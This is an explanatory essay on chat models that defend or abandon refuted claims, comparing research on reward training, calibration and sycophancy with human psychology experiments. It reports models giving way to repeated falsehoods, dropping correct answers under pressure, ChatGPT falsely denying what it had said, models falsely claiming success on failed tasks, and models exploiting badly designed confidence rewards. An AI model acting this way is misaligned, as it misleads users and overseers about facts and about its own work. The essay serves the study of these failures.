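Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so the original model's confidence was off by about 16 percentage points on average. According to the abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but calibration error fell under both. Xie and colleagues attribute the fall under GRPO to better accuracy, which narrows the gap when a model is overconfident. Only DPO made confidence noticeably worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

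The original model had already been trained with GRPO before the experiment, so the results show that supervised training can improve a reward-trained model's calibration, but not that reward training had worsened it. Better evidence that reward training worsens calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. They show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

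Qwen3-4B was severely miscalibrated. On a set of trivia questions, it got 54% right but had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 69% of its answers. At most 78% of those high-confidence answers can have been right, even if they included every correct answer. Only about 6% of its answers had a confidence between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 82% after supervised training.

Xie and colleagues' explanation is theoretical, but a small example makes it plausible. Suppose that the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" seven times in ten, and the model can't tell which times. Supervised training penalises it by −log of the probability it gave to the right answer, and the average penalty is lowest when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Now give it one point for each right answer instead. If it answers "yes" with probability *q*, its average score is

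0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest at q = 1. Reward training therefore pushes the model to answer "yes" every time. Its token probability then shows which answer scores best and no longer how likely that answer is to be right.

The argument above concerns token probability. It doesn't directly apply to stated confidence, because a reward for right answers is the same whether the model writes "60% sure" or "certain". Such a reward therefore doesn't train the model to state its confidence accurately. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models overstate their confidence, but this doesn't establish that the reward caused it. For the reasons above, raters' preferences plausibly push stated confidence up, though this goes beyond what Xie and colleagues measured.

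### Why a model digs in on one occasion and gives way on another

Chat models also have a reputation for agreeing with users, which may seem odd if training rewards confidence. *A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research* (2023) noted both habits in ChatGPT, which sometimes reversed a right answer when a user doubted it and sometimes kept its answer despite corrections.

In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025), researchers challenged the models' answers to 237 questions three times. The published counts imply that GPT-4o began with 166 right answers and 71 wrong ones. It changed 41 of the right answers to wrong ones and corrected 18 of the wrong ones. Each is about a quarter, so GPT-4o was about as likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. Gemini 2.0 Pro did a little better,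 changing 21% of its right answers to wrong ones and correcting 31% of its wrong ones.

On the incentive view, models have both habits because they produce whatever reply would be rated well after the latest message. A good reply gives a reason when a user asks why something is so, and usually accepts a fact when a user states one. Woodside did both, asking about the swap, which invited a defence, and stating that tequila has no sugar, which invited agreement. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models give too much weight to contrary advice but hold on to an answer they can see is their own.

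Models can give way even when the user offers no argument. One audit tested five models on 1,000 films and 1,000 novels. As the researchers describe it in Stuff (2026), a model first generated true and false statements about a work, then tried to verify them in a separate conversation. The researchers then repeated the model's false statements to it as if they were true, for example by claiming to love a scene that isn't in the work. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, Gemini and DeepSeek accepted falsehoods nearly half the time, ChatGPT and Grok resisted moderately well, and Claude resisted best.

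Repeating a false claim can be enough to make a chat model affirm it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona published in *Scientific Reports*. They gave seven models 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", and repeated each one 50 times in the same conversation. The share of responses that affirmed the false claim ranged from 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for GPT-3.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 3.1%, and the other four models stayed below 1.5%.

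GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at first and 18 by the fiftieth repetition, although the user had offered no new evidence. In some conversations, it switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the same statement. Consistency with its earlier replies can't have been the only influence on its answers, because the model would then have settled on one answer.

The annotators also counted a response as an affirmation if it rejected the statement but added another significant falsehood, so the rates include errors unrelated to giving way. A second experiment, with 33 increasingly forceful prompts that ended in insults, is even harder to interpret. ScholarPeer's *Repeated Falsehoods Can Make AI Models Change Their Minds* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 affirmed falsehoods on 22.2% of turns, but many of its replies were sarcastic and the annotators often disagreed about them.

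The researchers then showed each response that had affirmed a falsehood to the same model in a new conversation. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected every one, so they had evidently given way on claims they could recognise as false. This fits both the incentive view and the finding that models judge a claim more strictly when it is no longer in their own turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its errors, but it had made only four in 5,000 responses. Kelley reports in *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* that all seven models gave way more easily on obscure topics, which suggests that knowledge matters as well as pressure.

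All seven models are now old, but newer ones still abandon correct answers when challenged. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by UNESCO and University College London, for which researchers challenged correct answers about climate from 15 models. Every model abandoned a significant share of its correct answers, and most models did so at the first objection. Illingworth then held 27 similar conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and only ChatGPT gave in, after being told that the user was a scientist.

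Stating its confidence doesn't seem to make a model more resistant to persuasion. People tend to hold a belief more firmly after expressing it repeatedly, so *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) had models give a confidence score with each answer. In one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered resistance to persuasion by about 50 points on a set of hateful remarks and had mostly small effects on two other sets. The paper offers several explanations but does not test them.

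The incentive view doesn't easily explain the "seventeen" exchange, because a rater seems unlikely to reward a model for saying "No, it's still three" just after it has spelled out all four e's. One possible explanation is that developers also reward models for standing firm, to keep them from agreeing too readily. That helps only if a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, since otherwise it learns to stand firm on both.

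### Changing the reward for confidence

If the reward is the problem, changing it should help. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method, developed by Damani and colleagues in 2025, in which the model states a confidence *q* with each answer and the reward depends on both. A simple version is

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states q = p, and it then equals p². Claiming certainty earns 2p − 1 on average, which is lower by (1 − p)². At p = 0.7, honesty earns 0.49 and bluffing 0.40.

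Without the first *c* in the formula, the model could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models exploit badly designed rewards in practice, and that their accuracy falls most on harder questions. Even among rewards that resist this, some pushed models toward overconfidence and others toward underconfidence.

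Reinforcement learning also depends on the confidence figures a model already produces. A model that writes "95%" after nearly every answer rarely produces a "60%" for the reward to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* therefore adds a supervised step that first teaches the model to use a wider range of figures. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. These methods make a model's stated confidence more accurate, but they don't necessarily make it withdraw an answer when a user shows that the answer is wrong.

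### Changing the reward for admitting failure

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, tested what happens to admissions of failure when the reward doesn't depend on them. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve an arithmetic puzzle and to say so when it had failed. They then continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded only solved puzzles, and repeated this training 20 times.

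The 20 resulting models were about equally good at the puzzle, solving 34 to 49% of the test problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90%. The average fell only slightly, from 68% before the training to 63% after it, and ten models admitted more failures than the starting model while ten admitted fewer. The reward therefore left honesty to chance rather than steadily training it away. Tiny differences in how the computer rounded its calculations could move the rate from 19 to 85%.

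To test whether this was specific to admissions, the researchers taught the model to write "Thanks for the question" without a rule for when to use it. After reward training, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90%. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after reward training. Behaviour is therefore more likely to survive reward training if earlier training clearly specifies when it should occur.

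The study also found that GRPO directly discourages honest admissions of failure. It lowers the probability of everything in a below-average answer, including a sentence at the end admitting that the attempt failed. This effect worked against admissions in all 517 groups where the researchers could check it. Shielding those sentences raised the rate of admission by 19 percentage points in a pilot with three pairs of runs. However, removing the effect entirely did not eliminate the large differences between runs, so it is only part of the explanation.

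The obvious remedy is to reward models for admitting error. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, December 2025) does this by having the model report in a channel separate from its answer. A separate channel makes sense because an admission inside the answer may lower the answer's score. Feng and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that such rewards can be effective. But a reward can only strengthen behaviour that still occurs. In Feng's coding experiments, directly rewarding admissions could bring them back only while the model still produced some.

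Feng's team instead penalised the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. This roughly halved the spread between runs in the small model but made it somewhat worse at the puzzle. In a model with 7 billion parameters, false claims of success fell from 27% to 14% of failures, the share of failures it did not acknowledge fell from 21% to 2%, and the solve rate rose slightly.

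Whether the small model admitted failure depended more on cues for the wording of an admission than on evidence that it had failed. It became more likely to admit failure after the researchers inserted the paragraph break that normally came before an admission, and writing the start of the admission for it had a larger effect. Adding a message that the answer was incorrect, as a user might, did not make admissions any more consistent. However, the models were small, the tasks were artificial, and smaller tests on Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread.

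### What incentives leave unexplained

A reward for sounding knowledgeable doesn't determine what a model will say. It can explain ChatGPT's even tone, its apology for being "unclear" and its reluctance to withdraw its claim, but not why the claim was about sugar. ChatGPT could have defended its recipe just as confidently by explaining that orange juice replaces the liquid and adds acidity, which would have been true and would presumably have pleased a rater at least as much.

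Kalai and colleagues explain where a different kind of false claim comes from. They prove that a model trained to predict text will make errors even if its training text contains none, because some facts have no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will seldom get capital cities wrong, because they appear many times. The strength of tequila and the absence of sugar in plain spirits are much more like capital cities than obscure birthdays, and ChatGPT stated the fact about sugar correctly in the same conversation.

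The content of the claim makes more sense as an inference from the earlier conversation. Once ChatGPT had said the swap worked because the sweetness was similar, sugar was the natural explanation for that sweetness.

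## The view that people fail in the same way

A person defending the same recipe might also have switched from arguing about similar taste to arguing about sugar. People keep beliefs after learning that the evidence for them was fake, invent reasons for their own choices, and accept bad arguments of their own that they would reject from a stranger. On this view, a chat model that rewords a refuted claim shows a common human weakness.

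People also keep refuted claims, and people do reason, so the tequila replies don't prove that chat models do no reasoning at all. The human experiments support this argument well, but they give much less support to the further claim that people and models fail for the same reason.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard published an experiment in which students tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones. After 25 pairs of notes, the experimenter told some students that they had got 24 right and others that they had got only 10. The experimenter soon admitted that both scores were fake and unrelated to the students' answers. The students then estimated how well they had really done, and those given the high score still gave higher estimates than those given the low one.

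Vanity doesn't explain why a student would hold on to a score of 10, though it might explain why another would hold on to a 24. In a second experiment, observers watched the whole procedure, including the admission, and their opinions of the students' ability persisted too. Ross and colleagues suggested that people start looking for causes as soon as they hear a result. A student with a low score might remember misjudging a friend's mood, and the memory still seems relevant after the score has been withdrawn.

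Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross found more support for this in 1980. They had people read invented case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. Readers still believed in the connection they had read about after learning that the cases were fictitious, and writing down an explanation for it seemed to strengthen the belief.

The tequila conversation went the same way. ChatGPT had said that similar sweetness explained the swap, and this explanation stayed in the conversation after ChatGPT conceded that tequila contains no sugar. IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* describes another example. Phil Nguyen, who makes comic videos about chat models, told several of them about a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, which was just an ordinary cup held upside down. ChatGPT decided that it was a novelty item,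 and when Nguyen turned it the right way up on camera, ChatGPT concluded that it "must be one of those reversible cups". Seeing the cup upright removed any reason to think it was odd, but ChatGPT treated the change as another odd feature of the cup.

Ross and colleagues also found that students mostly dropped their false opinions of themselves when the experimenter described belief perseverance and how it might be affecting them. General warnings helped the models in *The Self-Correction Illusion* much less, but the explanation given to the students was much more specific, so a fair comparison would give a model the same detail.

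### Reasons made up afterwards

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, so position influenced their choices. But nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers asked about it.

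Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere but false account that fills a gap in someone's knowledge of their own reasons. The shoppers didn't know why they had chosen the pair, and gave a reason that sounded right.

People will even give reasons for choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. On 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected only about a quarter of these switches, even counting suspicions they mentioned afterwards. When they missed the switch, they explained the choice as if it were their own, sometimes praising a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

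The effect extends beyond snap judgements about faces. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which experimenters secretly reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and argued in detail for the opposite of what they had said.

ChatGPT's claim that it "was not suggesting that tequila contains sugar" was also a false account of its own earlier behaviour. But the people in the photograph experiment had only their memory to rely on, and the experimenter was deceiving them. ChatGPT had its original sentence in the context, and Woodside had just quoted the relevant phrase accurately.

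People also tend to think that such errors mostly happen to others. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot in 2002. In one of their studies, most students rated themselves better than the average student. After reading how common this is, about three quarters of those who had done so still said their ratings were accurate or even too modest. The bias blind spot is a mistaken opinion about one's own judgement, so it differs from Tsui's self-correction blind spot, which is a failure to fix a particular error.

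### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

The main experiment by Trouche and colleagues is the closest human parallel to moving a model's error into the user's turn. They gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems, each with one premise left unstated. For each problem, people chose one of five conclusions and wrote their reason. They then saw the problems again with an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant, and could change their own answer.

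On the fourth problem, the researchers presented a substitute answer as each person's own, and presented the person's real answer and argument as another participant's. The substitute was the right answer if the person had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer if they had been right.

After the researchers explained the trick, 53% of people said they had noticed it, though only a third of those could identify the problem. The main analysis left out the whole 53%. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer the researchers had falsely attributed to them. The figure was 58% in a second experiment with 174 people. The last row of the table, calculated from the published counts, shows how accurate people would have been if they had always kept the substitute answer.

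| People who missed the switch | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected their own argument for a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Rejected their own argument for a right answer | 41% | 43% |
| Right answers before the switch | 41% | 43% |
| Right answers after the switch | 62% | 64% |
| Right answers if they had ignored the argument | 59% | 57% |

Accuracy rose by 21 percentage points in both experiments, but the design produced most of that rise. More than half of these participants had started with a wrong answer, and the researchers had replaced every wrong answer with the right one. The rise therefore doesn't prove that people judge arguments better when a stranger seems to have written them.

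The difference between the first two rows is better evidence. Someone who ignored the arguments would have rejected good and bad ones equally often, but these people rejected the bad ones about 25 percentage points more often. They may have done so by solving the problem again rather than finding the flaw in the argument.

The second experiment also shows that seeing a problem twice isn't enough to make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Of the 86 who later missed the switch, 67 kept their quick answer, and the group abandoned right answers about as often as wrong ones (24% and 20%). They improved only when they believed they were judging someone else's argument.

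Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* reasonably objects that the results may describe people who weren't paying much attention, since those who noticed the switch tended to have done well on the problems. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had answered the switched problem correctly noticed the switch, compared with 41% of those who had answered it wrongly. Inattention could explain why people missed the switch, and perhaps why they had accepted their own bad arguments, but it doesn't explain why the same people then treated good and bad arguments differently. Still, the experiment can't show how careful reasoners treat their own arguments.

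People were more critical of their own arguments, and models of their own errors, when these were attributed to another speaker. However, the people in Trouche and colleagues' experiment believed both that someone else had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer. Disagreement alone may make people more careful, whoever wrote the argument. Mercier and Sperber (2019) report an experiment in which people read equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source did not seem to affect their evaluation. This suggests that people care less about who wrote an argument than about whether they agree with its conclusion. The evidence isn't decisive, because even the trusted sources were other people.

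The evidence about authorship is clearer for models. Kumaran and colleagues credited Gemma's visible answer to another model without telling Gemma that it had chosen differently. This alone removed Gemma's tendency to stick with the answer. To separate the effect of authorship from that of being told they had chosen differently, researchers could show people their own argument as a stranger's while leaving their recorded answer unchanged.

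The human experiment is also stronger because the errors were people's own, while researchers planted most of the models' errors. It isn't comparable even to Tsui's test of models on their own errors, because the models had to find the right answer, while people had it in front of them and only needed to keep it. A closer test would show a model its own wrong answer as if the user had given it, and the right answer as if the model had.

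### GPT-4o and the essay about Putin

People who agree to argue for a position they don't hold often move towards it afterwards. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people can relieve by changing those beliefs. In the classic accounts, the shift happens only if people feel they chose freely, because someone acting under orders can blame the orders.

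Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o. They had it write a positive or negative essay about Vladimir Putin, or an essay on an unrelated topic. They then asked it to ignore the essay and rate Putin according to its true view. Across 150 conversations, its ratings shifted strongly toward the essay's position.

An essay in the context might shift a model's later ratings without any human-like motive, because models tend to continue in the tone of the preceding text. Lehr and colleagues therefore ran 900 more conversations. In half, they ordered GPT-4o to write either a positive or a negative essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely but added that one kind would be more useful to them, as experimenters often do with people. The average ratings after positive and negative essays differed by 1.76 standard deviations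 when GPT-4o was ordered to write the essay and by 2.32 when it supposedly had a choice. Differences in essay quality, as rated by a Claude model, did not explain the larger gap.

About three quarters of the gap therefore appeared even when GPT-4o was given no choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that the preceding text may explain part of the effect, but they argue that it can't explain why choice increased it. They conclude that GPT-4o has "some functional analog to the human sense of self", but deny that this implies consciousness.

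They also note that the effects are far larger than any found in people. That comparison is misleading, because the usual measure divides the change in ratings by how much the ratings vary within a group. People differ in their opinion of Putin before they write anything, while 150 conversations with one model all start from the same network. The same change in opinion would therefore look much larger in the model.

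Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, with the user supplying the essay in some conversations. GPT-4o's ratings shifted whether the essay came from GPT-4o or the user. Dissonance can't explain a shift caused by an essay that GPT-4o did not write, so the result is strong evidence that the text alone can move the ratings. But they did not repeat the comparison between choice and orders, and about it they argue only that small changes to a prompt often have large and unexpected effects on a model.

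Cummins and colleagues overstate their case when they say that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. Kumaran's and Tsui's experiments both found that models do. Still, an essay can influence a model regardless of who wrote it, even if authorship matters in other situations. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that the model mimics human dissonance. They also said that new data contradicted their critics' evidence.

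The human effect is less secure than this debate assumes. Vaidis and Sleegers (2024) led *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, in which 39 laboratories in 19 countries tested 4,898 people. Writing an essay against their own opinion changed people's attitudes compared with writing a neutral one. But giving them more choice made no significant difference, according to *Investigators at University of Toulouse Detail Findings in Psychological Science* (2024), a notice in the *Psychology & Psychiatry Journal*. (People who reported feeling free did bring their attitudes into line with the essay, so the instructions may simply have failed to make enough people feel free.)

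GPT-4o therefore showed an effect of choice that thousands of people did not. Its training data presumably included many descriptions of dissonance theory and its classic experiments, so it may have learned how people are supposed to behave in them. If so, its resemblance to the textbook account would be weak evidence that it shares a mechanism with people.

### Walk or drive?

The "car wash" test allows a more direct comparison, since people and models have answered the same question. The test comes from a February 2026 social media post in which four chat assistants were asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but all four recommended walking.

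*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports a larger test by Opper, a company that sells access to many models through a single service. The models had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single attempt, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". When Opper asked each model ten times, five were right every time and 33 were never right. Of the 530 answers, 106 (20%) were right. The data firm Rapidata gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% said "drive".

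Opper has a commercial interest in these results, because the article goes on to recommend supplying models with examples and context, which Opper's product does. But the test is easy to repeat, and academic researchers have found the same error. The forced choice is a bigger problem. It ruled out asking what the user meant, and people only had to press a button, with nothing to make them think about it. If everyone who read the question properly said "drive" and the rest pressed a button at random, a share *g* of random answers would give

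1 − g/2 = 0.715, so g = 0.57.

Carelessness alone can therefore explain the human errors only if more than half of the 10,000 people answered at random. It seems more likely that some of them thought only about the distance.

Wunderlich compares the 71.5% of people who answered correctly with GPT-5, which was right seven times in ten. The two figures measure different kinds of reliability. Each person answered once, so the human figure may mean that most people would always get the question right and the rest would always get it wrong. But GPT-5 gave different answers to the same question.

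People do much better on a broader and more careful test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model might say "drive" only because it tends to choose the cautious option. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the hidden requirement, much as someone who only wants a gift card from the car wash can walk there. Human raters chose the more demanding option 96.5% of the time when it was necessary and 9.8% of the time when it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time when it was necessary, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 99% and 12%, distinguished the two cases about as well as the raters did, and the other nine models did so less well. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed.

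Li and colleagues also tested how distance affected the answers of seven open models. As the distance grew, the models moved from "walk" to "drive" along a similarly shaped curve whether the user wanted a car wash or a coffee. Needing the car at the car wash shifted the curve but did not override the effect of distance. For the car wash, six models still preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The people who said "walk" may have weighed distance in the same way, or they may have misread the question. Rapidata asked about only one distance, so its result can't distinguish these causes.

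### Noticing without acting on it

Some of the car wash answers resemble the tequila replies more closely, because the model stated the relevant fact but didn't use it. In Opper's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might need to drive the car into the car wash, then chose "walk". In its first attempt, Perplexity's Sonar argued that driving was greener because walking burns food energy. In all ten later attempts, it repeated the argument but switched its answer to "walk".

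In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of failure with 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and refused 27% of the tasks. It recognised the problem in another 44% but carried on anyway. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12 models, refused 55% and carried on after recognising the problem in 14%. The researchers had selected tasks that a strong model failed, so these rates don't apply to everyday questions. When asked outside the original task, the models could often supply the fact they had failed to use.

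Instructions can change whether a model uses such a fact. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the car wash question right in all 100 attempts when its only instruction was to work through the problem in a set structure. When the same instruction was part of a long prompt from a real product, the model was right at most 30% of the time.

Newer models do better, though unevenly. In May 2026, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, Christopher Horrocks asked a similar question about a car wash 100 feet away, mostly once per model and setting. Claude Opus 4.7 passed. GPT-5.5 passed with reasoning on but failed with it off. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in all three of its modes, and a new Mistral model did worse than the one it replaced. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models, but a right answer from one of these would mean little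 because the question is now famous. Marina Danilevsky, a scientist at IBM, said it no longer works as a test because models have learned it from Reddit.

The car wash test also covers only the first failure in the tequila conversation, which was drawing the wrong conclusion. Nobody asked the people who said "walk" how the car would get there. Many would presumably laugh and change their answer. The 71.5% therefore shows that people can make the same kind of mistake as models, but not that they persist in it.

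### Where the comparison breaks down

Trouche and colleagues interpret their results using Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's 2011 theory that human reasoning works best in discussion. On this theory, a speaker can save effort by starting with a weak argument, because the listener will point out any flaws and the speaker can then improve it. People's carelessness about their own arguments then does little harm as long as someone objects. ChatGPT's worst errors came after Woodside had objected, which is when a speaker is supposed to correct the argument. The human evidence therefore better explains why a speaker might make a claim without checking it than why a chat model keeps the claim after an objection.

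People also resist objections, but they often have motives that a chat model lacks. Someone who admits a mistake may look foolish, and both people in the argument will remember the admission the next day. A model normally starts each conversation with no record of the last one. If raters prefer a confident defence, post-training may have an effect similar to concern for reputation, but it happens before the conversation. The model has nothing to gain or lose by conceding to a particular user.

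People and chat models also differ in where a belief is stored, which affects whether it can be removed. The students in the 1975 experiment could not delete the fake score, or the reasons they had found for it, from memory. Much of a chat model's position can be in the text of the conversation, and anyone who controls that text can remove it. Gemma changed its answer far more often when researchers hid its first answer, and ChatGPT's position on plasma changed after the user regenerated a single reply.

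People's positions may depend on accidents of this kind more than they appear to. Nobody can make a person answer the same question twice from exactly the same state, so nobody knows how often a stubborn person would have defended the opposite view after a different opening remark. In the choice blindness experiments, people defended positions that an experimenter had tricked them into thinking were their own, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

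But even if irrelevant details influenced people and models equally often, the causes could differ. People who explain a choice of stockings have no access to what caused it, while a model may have the relevant words in its context and give them the wrong weight. This difference affects the remedy. Researchers can help a model find an error by editing the transcript to change whose turn contains it. To do the same with people, Trouche's team had to deceive them, and about half noticed the deception.

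### Errors that people notice but do not correct

People who give an appealing wrong answer can still have some sense that it is wrong. In a 2013 experiment by Wim De Neys, Sandrine Rossi and Olivier Houdé, 248 students answered the bat-and-ball question from the Cognitive Reflection Test and a similar question whose intuitive answer is right. About four fifths got the bat-and-ball question wrong, but they were less confident of that answer than of their answer to the easy question.

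These students apparently detected a conflict that they did not resolve, though some may have noticed nothing, since the drop in confidence is an average. As a group, they showed doubt when asked how sure they were, while the tone of ChatGPT's replies about tequila showed none.

People are also quick to detect slips. In the 1960s, Patrick Rabbitt found that people pressing keys in response to signals corrected many of their mistakes without any feedback. Later researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found a response that begins around the time of a wrong key press and peaks within about a tenth of a second. A slip of the finger differs from a false belief because the person already knows the right response. ChatGPT likewise had the right answer available once it had said that tequila contains no sugar.

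This early brain response to an error does not always lead people to report the error. In a 2001 study by Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, people had to look away from a flash, but their eyes sometimes moved briefly towards it, often without their noticing. The early response was about as strong after the slips they missed as after those they noticed, but a later response was much weaker after the missed ones.

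## Do models register errors that they do not report?

Chat models may resemble the people in the eye-movement experiment, whose brains responded to slips they never noticed. When ChatGPT denied having suggested that tequila contains sugar, its internal activity may have differed from its activity during a true statement, although the reply showed no sign of this. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked, but in an open model researchers can record every activation, which gives them far more detail than electrodes on a scalp.

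The claim that models lack self-awareness, a common explanation for failures like this one, is too vague to test. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on whether models can monitor and regulate their own processing in *Metacognition in LLMs*. They found no agreed definition of this ability, and they found studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether models have it.

Asking whether a model registers an error combines three questions, which the philosopher Eno Agolli separates in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026): what information the model contains, what information affects its decisions, and what information its judgements about itself can draw on. A model might contain a sign of an error that never affects its answers, or act on a sign that it cannot report. Researchers can study all three questions without settling whether models are conscious.

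### Reading errors from internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) gave four small open models questions from ten datasets, marked each answer right or wrong, and recorded the activations as the model wrote it. They then trained probes on these examples to estimate how likely a new answer was to be right.

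The probes worked best at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, probes scored 0.85 at those words and 0.71 at the last token of the reply. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored at most 0.74.

These scores are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. The probe therefore ranked about 85 of every 100 such pairs correctly, compared with 74 for the model's own judgement. The gap was wider on mathematics problems, where the probe scored 0.92 and the model's own judgement 0.60.

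The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because Orgad's team trained it on many marked answers from the same dataset, while the model judged its answers without such training. A probe can also score well by picking up on how hard the question is. A probe applied at the end of the trivia question, before the model had written anything, already scored 0.76. It could only have been predicting an error, since the model had not yet made one.

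Another of the team's experiments rules out this shortcut. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. All 30 answered the same question, so its difficulty couldn't help the probe choose. When the model was already mostly right, the probe improved accuracy only a little. When the model was mostly wrong but sometimes right, or gave many different answers, the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some cases. The model's activity must have contained information about which answer was right, but this information had little influence on the answer the model usually gave.

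This information was specific to the type of task. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on another usually did no better than the model's output probabilities, unless the two datasets required similar skills. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of truth and no universal one. A probe trained on trivia might therefore miss a contradiction about sugar.

The signal also weakened in the text after the answer, much as Chakrabarti found that output uncertainty fades soon after an error. It would still be available when a user objects, because the earlier reply remains in the context. The model can draw on its activity at those words when it writes the next reply, though it may not do so.

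### Whether confidence affects what a model does

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting models decline to answer. Four models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then saw the same questions with a fifth option for declining. The researchers measured confidence from the first-round token probabilities, adjusted to match accuracy on other questions.

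GPT-4o mostly declined the questions on which it had been less confident. Confidence predicted whether it answered or declined about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or features of its wording did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

To test for a cause, the researchers altered the activity of Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that it had answered correctly, 25 on which it had strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which the preference was weak. They used the difference in average activity between the two groups as a direction, similar to the one Tsui used for conversational roles. On 500 questions, Gemma declined 28.2% of the time when they left its activity alone, 7.0% when they added the direction, and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

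This is less conclusive than it sounds, because the direction came from Gemma's preference for answering over declining and may include a tendency to choose the fifth option, declining. Changing that tendency would change how often Gemma declined even if confidence had no effect. The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of the shift includes the probability of declining, which is very close to the result they want to explain. The first-round results avoid this problem because the researchers measured confidence before the models had the option to decline.

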